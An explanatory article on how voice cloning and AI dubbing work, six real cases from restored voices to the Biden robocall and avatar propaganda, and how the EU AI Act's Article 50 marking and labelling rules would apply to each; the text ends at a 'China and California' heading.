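# How disclosure and provenance rules separate legitimate synthetic speech from impersonation

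## How synthetic speech is made, and six uses the rules must sort

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer model produces or alters. It includes voices that don't imitate anyone, such as the stock voice that reads out directions in a navigation app. Synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person is called a voice clone, and a few seconds of that person's recorded voice are now enough to make one. Video platforms use this software to translate their creators' speech into other languages. People who have lost the ability to speak use it to talk in a voice close to their old one, and at least one chief executive has sent a synthetic likeness to present the company's results. Other people use it for fraud, or to make politicians appear to give instructions they never gave.

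Legislators, platforms and software companies have looked for rules that permit the useful items on this list and stop the rest. One approach requires a notice on everything that looks or sounds real. A second exempts certain purposes, such as translation, a third depends on whether the person depicted consented, and a fourth punishes deception without restricting the technology. A fifth attaches to each file a record of how it was made and lets other people judge. These approaches often give different results for the same recording because each depends on a different fact about it. How synthetic speech is made determines which of those facts anyone can learn from the file itself.

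### From a short recording to a voice clone

Cloning a voice used to take many recordings of the speaker. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026), a paper on video dubbing, describes the move from those methods to "zero-shot" models, which need no training on the individual speaker. The developer trains such a model once, on speech from many people, and the model learns how voices differ in general. To clone a new voice, the user then supplies a short sample of it. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people with a speech disorder, states that cloning requires seconds of reference audio and the text to be spoken.

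*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) gives a clear example of how a voice sample steers the output. The researchers started with a model that generates a video and its soundtrack from a written description but does not let the user choose the voice. Their software feeds the sample into that model in two forms. The first is a compressed version, a sequence of numbers called latents that preserves how the sound changes over time. The software places the latents before the audio to be generated, so that the new speech continues from the sample. The second is a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that represents the voice as a whole and adjusts every piece of the new audio. The model then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text, the latents and the embedding, until speech remains.

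The researchers turned a general video model into a cloning tool by adding one linear layer, which is a single grid of multiplying weights, and training the model further for a comparatively short time. They set the layer's weights to zero at the start so that the model behaved exactly as before until training changed them. This complicates any rule that treats "voice cloning products" as a separate class of software, because the maker of a general video generator can add voice cloning with modest effort.

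To score a clone, researchers feed the real voice and the copy to a separate network that recognises speakers. The network turns each into an embedding, *a* and *b*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. The test covered 674 speaker-text pairs with 30 speakers. An enhanced version of the model, with five billion parameters, scored higher than five strong cloning systems on each of three such networks.

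Those networks come from speaker verification, the technology that lets a telephone service check a caller's identity by voice. Developers of cloning software therefore compete on a score that indicates how well a copy would pass an identity check. A dubbing company wants a high score for the same reason a fraudster does. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which documents another zero-shot model, lists impersonation, synthesis without consent and attacks on speaker-verification systems as things the cloning feature may enable. The score is weaker evidence of how a copy sounds to people, since one that scores well on three networks might still sound wrong to a colleague or a relative.

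Some cloned speech is used only to train software, so a warning label on it would inform nobody. For example, speech-recognition software often fails people with dysarthria, a disorder in which weak or poorly controlled muscles distort speech, and collecting more recordings to improve the software burdens those same people. In one speech-recognition study, researchers took a single recording from each speaker in a research collection, used a cloning model to produce new sentences in that voice, and adapted a recogniser with the results. They wanted to know whether the clones keep the traits of disordered speech or smooth them away.

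### How AI dubbing works

AI dubbing translates recorded speech and speaks it in another language, often in a clone of the original voice. According to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, Amazon researchers set out the basic sequence of steps in January 2020, and commercial products still follow it.

Dubbing software first identifies the language and transcribes the speech. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. YouTube lets creators set a video's language and warns in its help pages that a wrong setting produces a mistranslated dub.

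Translation comes next, and the new sentence has to take about as long to say as the old one, a match in timing that specialists call isochrony. YouTube's help pages say it will not dub speech so fast that the result would be "unlistenable, sped-up". *X-Dubbing* (2026) presents a system in which the translator and the speech generator work within a shared time limit, and feedback from the finished speech is used to refine the translator. The paper tests the system only on French monologues dubbed into English with one visible speaker. Even a good dub therefore contains wording that a model chose partly because it fitted the time available, and creators who publish dubs in languages they do not know cannot check the sentences spoken in their voice.

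In the third step the software speaks the translated text. *DiFlowDubber* (2026) defines the task as generating speech from the subtitle text, a reference recording of the voice and the video. The speech should keep the voice, match the lips and carry the emotion visible on screen. Products differ in how much of the speaker they keep. YouTube's early dubs used stock synthetic voices, and as late as April 2025 its guidance stated that the tone and emotion of the original did not carry over. A later feature, Expressive Speech, transfers pitch, intonation and energy. Meta's dubbing clones the creator's voice. A dub in a stock voice is synthetic speech but clones nobody, so a rule about synthetic audio would cover it but a rule about likeness would not.

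The software then mixes the new voice with the background sound, which it has separated from the original track. Many dubs stop there.

The remaining step, lip-sync re-rendering, changes the speaker's mouth in the video to match the new audio. Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads YouTube's dubbing product, described it to the magazine Digital Trends as "intricate pixel-level changes". Rijo reports that as of October 2025 YouTube's system handled video only up to 1080p resolution. Several earlier methods blanked out the area around the lips and had a model fill it in, which often left visible flaws. Newer ones edit the footage without blanking out the lips. *JUST-DUB-IT* generates the dubbed sound and picture together, and aims to cope with turned heads, partly hidden faces and strong expressions.

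One obstacle to lip-sync re-rendering is that the person in the footage is already mouthing other words. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this the source-mouth conflict in *VidDub*. They tested their remedy on 498 clips in 15 groups of languages, using SyncNet, a network that measures how well lips match sound. Their system came first in all 15 groups, with an average lead of 0.78 points on SyncNet's confidence score. Lip-sync re-rendering therefore no longer works only for English and a few other languages.

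Re-rendering the mouth matters for the rules because it removes a clue that the speech is dubbed. Viewers of a conventionally dubbed film can see that the mouth and the words do not match, so nobody has to tell them that the actor did not speak Italian. Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences* promotes the feature to creators by saying "it looks like you're actually speaking the language". This is convenient for the creator, but the resulting video realistically shows something that never happened.

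### Restored voices and avatars

The synthesis step also works alone, with a person typing the words. People who cannot speak have long used text-to-speech programs, and the older ones give everyone much the same robotic voice. Jori Fleisher, a doctor who directs a care centre for a rare degenerative brain disease, told the Associated Press that such a voice adds to the stigma patients already face and can push them to withdraw from relationships (*A neurological disorder stole her voice. Jennifer Wexton takes it back*).

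Patients who want something better usually bank their voices, recording enough speech early in an illness for software to build a clone later. This is difficult because they have to start before they feel much need to. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US House of Representatives, tried to bank her voice through an Apple program late in 2023, but her illness had already changed her speech too much for the program to use. Because she was a politician, hours of her old speeches survived and could be used instead. Most patients have no such archive, but cloning now requires less audio, so a few seconds from a family video might replace a formal banking session.

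A voice clone made from old recordings copies their speaking style as well as the sound of the voice. Wexton's clone was made mostly from speeches, and she said it made everyday remarks sound "like some big proclamation". She did not use it for everyday requests, such as asking her husband for the ketchup, and her two sons disliked it.

Avatar software generates a video of a presenter speaking a script the user has written. A consented avatar is a synthetic likeness of a real person, made and used with that person's permission. Some depict the customer, such as an executive who would rather not film each announcement. Others depict actors. A vendor pays an actor to perform for the camera, builds an avatar from the footage and adds it to a library for rent. Customers the actor has never met then write the scripts, often years after the actor gave permission.

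### Three questions about the same file

Wexton's clone came from ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells voice cloning, as did the voice Eric Adams used to telephone residents in Mandarin when he was mayor of New York. Someone who received both recordings without names, dates or context might work out that a model had produced them, and might recognise the two politicians. But they could not tell from the sound alone that Wexton could no longer speak, that Adams had never learned Mandarin, or that both had approved the use of their voices. A forger with the same software and a few seconds of either voice could have made a similar recording.

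A few tools can add the missing information. A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without equipment; for audio, it is spoken. A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file, or attached to it, that software can read. Some marks are watermarks, which are hidden in the sound or picture itself. Others are provenance metadata, a signed record that accompanies a file and describes how it was made and edited. A detector is a classifier that estimates from the signal alone, without labels or marks, whether speech is synthetic. A false positive is a genuine or lawful recording that a detector wrongly flags as fake.

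Even a perfect detector would show only whether a model produced the speech. It would leave two other questions unanswered, and public argument about "deepfakes" tends to treat all three as one.

Whether speech is synthetic depends on how it was produced, and a recording can be partly synthetic. A dubbed video may show a real person in a real room, with an artificial voice and a small artificial area around the mouth. Knowing whether speech is synthetic doesn't show whether it is deceptive. A genuine recording with a false date can mislead an audience as thoroughly as a voice clone can, and a human mimic can forge a phone call without software.

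The person depicted may consent to a recording session, the making of a clone, a translation, a particular script, or any script a paying customer writes. Consent to one of these does not imply consent to another.

Whether synthetic speech misleads its audience depends on who is listening and the context in which they hear it. Cinema audiences know that films use effects. Viewers of a reel with a notice attached are informed, but if somebody downloads, crops and reposts the reel, the same voice may mislead new viewers. People may be wrong about who is talking, whether an event took place, what a speaker can do, or whether the speaker stands behind the words. These errors differ a good deal in the harm they do.

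Impersonation means presenting synthetic speech as a real person's own, in order to mislead, without that person's authority. People use the word "deepfake" much more loosely. When Wexton spoke to the House in her cloned voice, her colleague Don Beyer told NPR, the US public radio network, that people dislike "bad deepfakes" but that this was "a good deepfake", then added that it was not really a fake (Sprunt, 2024). Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a New York privacy group, used the word more harshly about a clone that Adams had commissioned of himself: "The mayor is making deepfakes of himself" (reprinted in Governing's *The mayor is making deepfakes of himself*, 2023). Both politicians had consented, but Beyer and Cahn differed over what the listeners understood.

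### Six test cases

The dubbed creator is by far the most common of the six. A person films a video in one language, and a platform publishes it in others with a synthetic voice and sometimes a re-rendered mouth. On Facebook and Instagram, creators choose whether to turn this on. Meta (2025) says that its software mimics the sound and tone of the creator's voice, that lip sync is optional, and that every translated reel is labeled "Translated with Meta AI". Viewers can select "Don't translate" to get the original. Meta opened the feature worldwide in August 2025 with English and Spanish. By July 2026, Instagram supported 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Japanese and German.

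YouTube handles consent differently, switching dubbing on by default for eligible creators, who can review, delete or replace individual tracks or turn the feature off. It labels the output "auto-dubbed", whereas Aloud, a Google tool from 2022, required creators to state that their dubs were synthetic. Lip sync was still a pilot when YouTube announced the wider release of dubbing in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, which Rijo dates to February 2026.

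AI-dubbed videos have very large audiences. Meta's *2026* (2026), a business update from January, reports that hundreds of millions of people watch AI-translated videos every day. In April the company's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that over half a billion users on each of Facebook and Instagram watched them every week, according to Meta's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). YouTube (2026) reports that millions of channels use auto dubbing, in 27 languages, and that more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. The companies produced these figures themselves, and the two companies' audience figures aren't comparable because YouTube's leaves out anyone who watched for less than ten minutes, while Meta gives no such threshold. A rule that covers all realistic synthetic speech affects these videos first, and a detector that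 flags all synthetic speech would flag enormous numbers of them.

The restored voice belongs to Wexton, a Virginia Democrat. In 2023 doctors diagnosed her with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that affects movement and speech, and she announced that she would not run for re-election. After ElevenLabs saw her speak through an older text-to-speech app, it contacted her office, and her aides sent the company recordings, mostly of her speeches as a member of Congress. She types her words on a tablet, arranges them with a stylus and presses play. She first used the clone in July 2024 to speak with President Joe Biden in the Oval Office, and on 25 July she addressed the House with it. NPR described this as the first use of an AI-cloned voice on the House floor.

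Nobody in the chamber had reason to misunderstand, because Wexton had introduced the voice in a public video beforehand and discussed it in interviews, and the words were her own. She still treated the clone as dangerous. Only three people had access to it, and her team tightened the program's security. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that he was "all for this application" but warned against letting moving stories distract from the abuses. He wanted voice-cloning companies to record how audio was made, keep copies of everything their customers generate and know who those customers are. Wexton, the clearest beneficiary among the six cases, agreed that the technology needed more guardrails.

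In May 2025, an executive avatar presented the first-quarter results of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. *Klarna's CEO Used an AI Clone of Himself to Report Quarterly Earnings* (Shibu, 2025) describes a video of one minute and 23 seconds that showed a realistic likeness of the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. The avatar opened with "It's me, or rather my AI avatar" (AI Magazine, *Klarna*). It later mentioned the company's growth in the United States, which *As BNPL giant Klarna signs on more customers, more could struggle* (McKenna, 2025) puts at 33 per cent. Klarna had already released an AI-generated video of its chief executive for financial results in 2024, and Digital Planet's *Klarna Used an AI-generated CEO to Share Financials. Will More Companies Follow?* (2024) reported experts' warnings that the practice could reduce trust.

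Siemiatkowski explained his decision to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*, by saying that he had yet to meet a chief executive who looked forward to quarterly results and calls with investors. He clearly consented, and the use of synthetic speech is clearly disclosed to anyone who watches from the beginning. But a clip that starts ten seconds in would show him talking about revenue, with no sign that he had not recorded it.

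In January 2024, ahead of New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a robocall in which an unauthorised clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Associated Press, in its report on Wexton, called it the most notable malicious use of voice cloning, and noted that people quickly reported the call and that those behind it faced serious consequences. The deception depended entirely on the speaker's identity. The same message would have had little effect from an anonymous caller, but from the candidate himself it might have seemed like an instruction. A phone call also has no picture, account name or caption to help listeners check who is speaking, so any label has to be audible.

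The Adams calls used the same channel three months earlier. On 16 October 2023 Adams told reporters that his office had been sending residents automated calls in his own cloned voice, in languages he does not speak. The calls promoted city hiring events and a series of concerts. Associated Press (2023) found that they did not disclose the use of AI or that the mayor speaks only English. According to ABC 17 News, a spokesperson said that the office used ElevenLabs' tool and that native speakers checked the translations before the calls went out in Spanish, Yiddish, Mandarin, Cantonese and Haitian Creole.

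At the press conference, Adams defended the calls as a service, saying "I've got to run the city" and that he had to reach people in languages they understood (Klie, 2023, *NYC Mayor Uses Voice Tech for Multilingual Robocalls*). The same day, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2023), which Cahn runs, called the city's use of AI "deeply irresponsible" and pointed out that the mayor had disclosed the calls while launching a plan for responsible AI. Its statement referred to dozens of languages, far more than the five the mayor's office named. Associated Press' *Can New York's mayor speak Mandarin?* (2023) summarised the group's complaint as one about misleading residents. Adams gave that complaint some support when he told reporters that people kept stopping him in the street to say they had not known he spoke Mandarin.

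One use is the licensed avatar in propaganda. Synthesia, a London company that sells avatar videos, paid actors and models to perform for the camera and built a library of avatars from the footage. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that some of these models' avatars had appeared in videos praising Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso's military government. The models had agreed to become avatars, but a customer they did not know had written the script. Viewers saw what looked like a Traoré supporter, though the model had expressed no opinion about him.

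| Case | Is it synthetic? | Did the person depicted agree? | Is the audience misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dubbed creator | Voice, and the mouth if lip sync is on | Yes: by opting in on Meta, by not opting out on YouTube | Unlikely while the platform's label stays with the video |
| The restored voice | Voice only | Yes | No |
| The executive avatar | Voice and picture | Yes | No, if they see the opening |
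| The Biden robocall | Voice only | No | Yes, about who was speaking |
| The Adams calls | Voice only | Yes | In part: the message was the mayor's, the command of Mandarin was not |
| The licensed avatar in propaganda | Speech and picture | To the likeness, but not to the message | Yes, about whether a real person holds these views |

The first column hardly varies, so it cannot sort the cases. Consent and honesty go together in the first four rows but not in the Adams calls, so a regulator has to check both. Mayor Adams commissioned the clone of his voice and the city checked the translations, yet some listeners came away falsely believing that he spoke their language. How serious this is remains a matter of judgement. The job fairs were real, and a resident who attended one because of the call lost nothing. But an elected politician gained a reputation for speaking voters' languages without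 having learned them, and a sentence at the start of each call saying that the voice was synthetic would have prevented it.

The Adams calls are made in almost the same way as the dubbed creator's reel. Both use a consenting speaker's voice in a language the speaker may not know, and nothing in the sound of either reveals this. But a viewer on Instagram sees a notice and can switch to the original, and a resident who answers the phone gets neither. A rule that exempts translation would allow both, while one that requires disclosure to the listener would allow the reel but not the calls.

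The propaganda videos show another way consent and honesty can diverge. Synthesia had a signed agreement with each model, so the videos would have complied with a rule that required only the depicted person's permission for a synthetic likeness. Yet they deceived viewers and made the models spokespeople for a government they had never endorsed. Unlike the Biden robocall, the videos did not depend on a stolen likeness. To prohibit them, a consent rule would have to require permission for each particular use, which would be a heavy requirement for library avatars because customers rent them to write new scripts whenever they like.

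## Label whatever looks and sounds real: the European rule

The Adams calls and the propaganda videos show why a regulator might want a rule that depends on neither consent nor honesty. Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is such a rule. It depends mainly on how a recording was made and how real it seems. Companies that make generative software must mark its output, and professionals who publish realistic output must tell the audience that a machine made or altered it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

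The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, in 155 paragraphs with many worked examples. The Commission approved the content on 20 July, but formal adoption had to wait for the translations, according to its covering communication (European Commission, 2026). The download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), offered 23 language versions when last updated on 5 November. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so some of the interpretations described here may change.

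### Why label by origin

When people hear a politician, an employer or a relative speak, they give the words weight partly because that person chose to say them. The Commission wants people to be able to make informed decisions about what they hear, and it connects this with personal autonomy as well as with fraud and the health of elections. On this view, listeners have a right to know that a voice is synthetic even when they lose nothing by not knowing, like the residents Adams called.

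Labelling by origin also avoids the problem of proving intent. A recording does not show why it was made, so a regulator who has to prove intent must find the maker and reconstruct the plan, usually long after the call or clip has had its effect. The publisher, however, knows at publication whether a model produced the speech. Article 50 puts the duty to label on the party that has this information, and an authority then needs to establish only that the speech was synthetic, realistic and unlabelled. Content can count as a deep fake in the EU sense even if its publisher did not mean to deceive anyone.

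If the law exempts a purpose, someone will claim it falsely. When a complaint arrives, forgers will call a fake endorsement a parody or a rewritten speech a loose translation. The customer who made the Traoré videos could have called them creative work. A rule that covers all realistic speech leaves less to argue about, and honest publishers need to add little more than an icon or a spoken sentence. The law firm Paul Weiss stresses in its briefing for companies, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), that Article 50 requires openness about AI and does not restrict it.

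These arguments work best on publishers with a reputation to protect, such as a mayor's office or a listed company, which will generally obey a clear rule. Someone who uses a stolen voice to tell voters to stay at home will not, because a label would defeat the purpose. For that person, the rule matters only as an extra charge once they have been identified. The EU's legislators also did not fully accept the argument against exemptions. Article 50 contains several, and the hardest questions about synthetic speech concern where those exemptions end.

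### The mark that software reads

Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies and other bodies that develop a generative system and put it on the EU market under their own name. It covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. Providers must mark the output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. The Commission treats a mark without a detection tool as a breach. In a video with sound, the provider must mark both the picture and the sound. The rule still applies when synthetic material is mixed with real footage, so it covers a dub in which only the voice is artificial.

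The Act requires the marking technique to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Under the Commission's definitions, an effective technique lets people tell the system's output from other content, and a reliable one does so accurately in normal conditions. A robust technique still does so after ordinary alterations or a deliberate attack, and an interoperable one works across different providers' tools. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art, so a provider need not use technology that is not yet on the market.

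A voluntary Code of Practice gives the practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission released it on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the drafters found no single technique that could meet all four standards. Signatories therefore mark most content with both time-stamped provenance metadata and a watermark. An earlier draft would also have required a watermark that the public could read in audio, images and video, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the final version softened this requirement.

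Such a mark records little more than that an AI model made or changed the file. The Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose, because the mark concerns how the content was made and data protection law limits what else they can process. The record-keeping that Hany Farid wants from voice-cloning companies would therefore need a different rule. A mark on the Traoré videos could have shown that software produced the speaker, but not who wrote the script or that the human model had never agreed to it.

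The marking duty also applies only to complete systems. Providers of open-source systems must comply, but a developer who publishes only a component, such as a voice-cloning model that others must build into a product, does not have to build in marking, though the Commission encourages it. A forger with some technical skill can download such a model and run it without any commercial provider adding a mark to the file.

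Marking has three exceptions: systems that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, and criminal investigations that the law authorises. The exempt examples include grammar correction, noise reduction, transcripts of conversations and AI translations of text. They also include technology that lets people with disabilities communicate, where it only transforms authentic human input. The Commission names two kinds: augmentative and alternative communication (devices and programs that speak for people who cannot) and customised neural voices (synthetic voices built for one user). A second list, of changes that do require a mark, includes the synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

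Wexton's and Adams's clones both came from ElevenLabs, but they fall on opposite sides of this line. The difference is who is typing and why, which a provider often cannot see. ElevenLabs could run a separate service for patients and check who qualifies, or it could mark everything, since the exception allows marks but doesn't require them. Marking everything is simpler, but a listener's software would then flag a patient's own words as artificial.

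### The label that people see or hear

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to disclose deep fakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The audience must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The disclosure duty does not cover private use, and the Commission reads this exclusion generously. Its examples include individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, took the earlier draft to mean that a private person might still have to disclose deep fakes on matters of public interest, but the July text lists the exclusion without that qualification. A creator who regularly earns money from videos counts as a professional. Someone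 who clones a politician's voice as a private joke does not have to label it under this law, though the joke may break other laws.

Under the Act, a deep fake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles something existing, and that falsely appears authentic or truthful. The Commission divides this definition into four conditions, all of which must be met.

The content must first resemble its subject to an appreciable degree, though it need not be identical. The deployer compares the distinctive features of the two. A voice clone that speaker-recognition software accepts as the real speaker would easily meet this requirement.

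The subject must also exist, but the Commission interprets "existing" broadly. It includes people and things that could plausibly exist or have existed, and excludes only the impossible, such as dragons or humans who fly unaided. A fictional presenter generated by software can therefore be a deep fake. So, apparently, can a realistic stock voice that imitates nobody, since the Commission counts a person's voice among the things that content can resemble. The aim is to catch fabricated witnesses and customers, who mislead people as effectively as cloned ones do. But "existing" normally has a narrower meaning, which a company could use to challenge the Guidelines in court.

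The third condition lists what content can depict: persons, objects, places, entities or events. It excludes very little, because "entities" covers animals and "events" covers almost any realistic scene.

The fourth and most important condition is that the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, including whether a real person took part, while truthfulness concerns whether its claims are correct. Because the definition joins the two with "or", a video in which every figure is accurate is still a deep fake if the person in it never spoke the words. The deployer has to judge how the content appears to the whole audience it can foresee, including children and elderly people where they are likely to be watching, and cannot rely on what an average person would notice. The deployer need not anticipate strangers reposting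 the content beyond that audience.

One of the Commission's own examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The Klarna video is similar, and neither Siemiatkowski's consent nor the accuracy of the revenue figures changes its classification. The video opens by introducing its speaker as an AI avatar, so it arguably never falsely appears authentic and falls outside the definition. This hardly matters in practice, because that introduction is also the disclosure that Article 50(4) requires. It matters more for viewers who arrive ten seconds later. The Commission expects a further disclosure, where possible, when people are likely to miss the beginning, as they may with results videos, which circulate in clips.

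Cloned voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games and animation are not deep fakes, provided they deceive nobody about who the narrators are. An audiobook publisher may use a clone of an actor's voice for the villain without a label if listeners know the voice is cloned, but it would have to label the clone if it sold the book as the actor's own performance. A newspaper podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters to discuss the news is a deep fake, because its audience expects to hear the presenters themselves.

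Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar need only a lighter form of disclosure. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor still counts as a deep fake, but the studio may disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. According to DLA Piper, this can mean in the end credits. Garina notes that the Code gives little detail on the form this flexible disclosure should take. To guard against the abuse described earlier, the Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so ambiguous content and content that both informs and entertains must carry the ordinary label. The Traoré videos would need that label on either ground.

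### Does a restored voice need a label?

The assistive exception in Article 50(2) exempts the software company from marking the output. Article 50(4) has no such exception, and its duty applies independently. A legislator who speaks at work through a clone of their former voice is using an AI system professionally, so whether they must disclose it under Article 50(4) depends on whether the result is a deep fake.

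The best argument that a restored voice is not a deep fake comes from paragraph 116 of the Guidelines. There the Commission accepts that minor changes to existing content, such as colour correction, noise reduction and improving accessibility, may not turn it into a deep fake. A restored voice makes the speaker's message accessible without changing its substance. In its passage on marking, the Commission also describes assistive speech as a transformation of authentic human input, so it would be odd to treat the output as a false appearance.

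However, paragraph 116 fits this case badly. It concerns insignificant aspects of existing content, but a person who types has no recording to improve, because the software generates all of the sound. The voice is also a significant aspect, since listeners recognise the speaker by it. The Commission's definition of authenticity includes how content came about, and a radio listener who did not know about the illness would believe that the speaker had said these words aloud.

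Whether a restored voice needs a label probably depends on the context of each speech. When Wexton addressed the House, her audience already knew about the clone, so under European rules the fourth condition would not be met and no label would be due. A radio campaign advert aimed at strangers would more likely need one. In an interview, the host's introduction would serve as the label. The Act does not cover conversations at home. This is workable, but it gives the company a clear exemption and leaves the disabled speaker to make a new legal judgement for each audience. The Commission could remove that burden by adding restored voices to its list of things that are not deep fakes.

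Under a blanket exemption, an aide could type words that the patient never chose, and listeners would hear them in the patient's voice. Wexton's office limited access to three people for this sort of reason. But a label identifying the voice as synthetic would not expose the aide either, so this risk is a weak argument for requiring patients to label their speech.

### Is a dub a translation or a voice clone?

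The July text does not mention dubbing, so publishers have to infer from related examples whether it needs a label. India and New York avoid this problem by expressly exempting translation.

The Commission's list of things that need no mark includes both transcription of the original speech and translation of the transcript. If that exemption also covered the later steps of dubbing, the finished dub would need no mark either. The exception for systems that do not substantially alter the material "or the semantics thereof" gives this argument some support, because a dub puts the speaker's meaning into another language.

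The argument fails at the third step. Speaking the translation in the creator's cloned voice synthesizes realistic speech in a specific person's voice, which the Commission expressly says requires a mark. The exempt item covers only translations of text. Dubbing also preserves meaning less exactly than the argument requires, because the software selects wording partly to fit the time available. The provider of a dubbing tool must therefore mark the new audio, and also the picture if it is re-rendered for lip sync.

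A radio broadcast is the most useful comparison for deciding whether a dubbed reel needs a visible label. The Commission says that adjusting the volume or removing noise does not make a broadcast a deep fake if the words and the way of speaking stay the same. A dub in a cloned voice replaces the words and usually alters the delivery. It resembles a real person and shows them saying things they never said. Instagram promotes its dubbing feature by telling creators they will look as if they are speaking the language, which is close to the fourth condition for a deep fake. On this reading, a professional creator's dubbed reel is a deep fake and needs a label.

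The counter-argument is that audiences have watched dubbed films for generations, and content that nobody expects to be authentic is not a deep fake. This is somewhat persuasive for a stock voice laid over lips that visibly form other words. It becomes less persuasive as voice clones and re-rendered mouths improve, particularly on a platform where dubs and originals appear in the same feed. Feature films dubbed in the actors' cloned voices would probably also count as deep fakes, because the Commission includes simulated performances, even partial ones, among the elements that affect what an audience believes. A line in the credits would be enough to disclose the cloned voices in these films.

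It is also unclear who must provide the label. On Facebook and Instagram, creators switch translation on, so a professional creator is the deployer. The Commission lets deployers rely on a platform's labelling tool if the disclosure is clear, so "Translated with Meta AI" may meet the requirement, though viewers cannot tell from it that the voice is a clone. YouTube dubs by default, and a creator who never touched the setting has hardly decided to use the system. That makes YouTube look like a deployer. Its label, "auto-dubbed", does not mention AI, although under the Code a custom label must keep the letters "AI" as its main visual element, according to Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*.

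### Spoken notices, signatories and fines

Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the Code provides for audio disclaimers where a visual label is impossible, as on a phone call. DLA Piper specifies that audio-only content gets a spoken disclaimer at the start, and according to Dignited, live and long recordings need reminders. A half-minute automated call would need one plain sentence. It would have to be in the language of the call, because the Commission requires disclosures that the actual audience can easily understand. Adams's office already had native speakers checking each translation, so adding the sentence would have taken very little work.

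A call that could answer questions would also come under Article 50(1), which covers systems that converse with people. The system's provider would have to design it to disclose that it is a machine, and an AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A tone or jingle may accompany the spoken disclosure but cannot replace it.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) now lists 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labelling, with some names on both. Google, Meta, Synthesia and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai have signed the marking section. Meta and Synthesia are not listed for the labelling section, which fits their view of themselves as toolmakers whose customers do the publishing. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate,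 so authorities will check signatories mainly against its measures. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A dubbing start-up with a turnover of two million euros would face a fine of at most 60,000 euros. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who believes a publisher has broken the rule may complain to them.

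Only the marking duty started late. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) explains that providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to begin marking. That period is over. Deployers received no such delay, but the Commission does not require labels on deep fakes generated before 2 August. An advert with a cloned voice that was rendered in July and broadcast in October therefore seems to need no label. The exception does not extend to new videos made with a library avatar built years ago, because each new script produces a new video. For text, the date of publication counts instead of the date of generation.

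### The six cases under Article 50

Article 50 applied to none of the six cases when they happened. The calls and Wexton's speech took place in the United States, and the rest happened or, like the dubbed creator's reels, began before August 2026. If the same events occurred in the EU today, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Case | Machine-readable mark, owed by the provider | Visible label, owed by the deployer |
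|---|---|---|
| The dubbed creator | Yes | Probably, if the creator or platform acts professionally |
| The restored voice | No | Unclear; probably not where the audience already knows |
| The executive avatar | Yes | Yes, and again for viewers who miss the opening |
| The Biden robocall | Yes | Yes, if its maker acted professionally |
| The Adams calls | Yes | Yes, spoken in the language of each call |
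| The licensed avatar in propaganda | Yes | Yes |

The rule helps most with the Adams calls. A consent test would not identify the problem with them, and it would be hard to name a victim under a fraud law, but a duty to disclose addresses the problem directly. The rule helps less with the propaganda videos. On paper it applies even to a customer in Burkina Faso, because the Commission includes foreign deployers who post deep fakes on the open internet. But a properly labelled video would still show a human model praising a government they never chose to praise, and viewers could easily take an "AI" icon to mean that software had touched up a real supporter.

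Under Article 50, the robocall's maker would be liable without any proof of intent, which helps investigators. But someone could comply by announcing that the voice was synthetic and then urge people not to vote. The Commission says explicitly that a label does not make content lawful if other laws forbid it, so a complaint about the message has to rest on those laws. Disclosure can sometimes help the publisher under those laws too. In France, according to DLA Piper, spreading AI-made words or images of an identifiable person without consent is an offence unless the artificial origin is evident or expressly disclosed.

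### China and California

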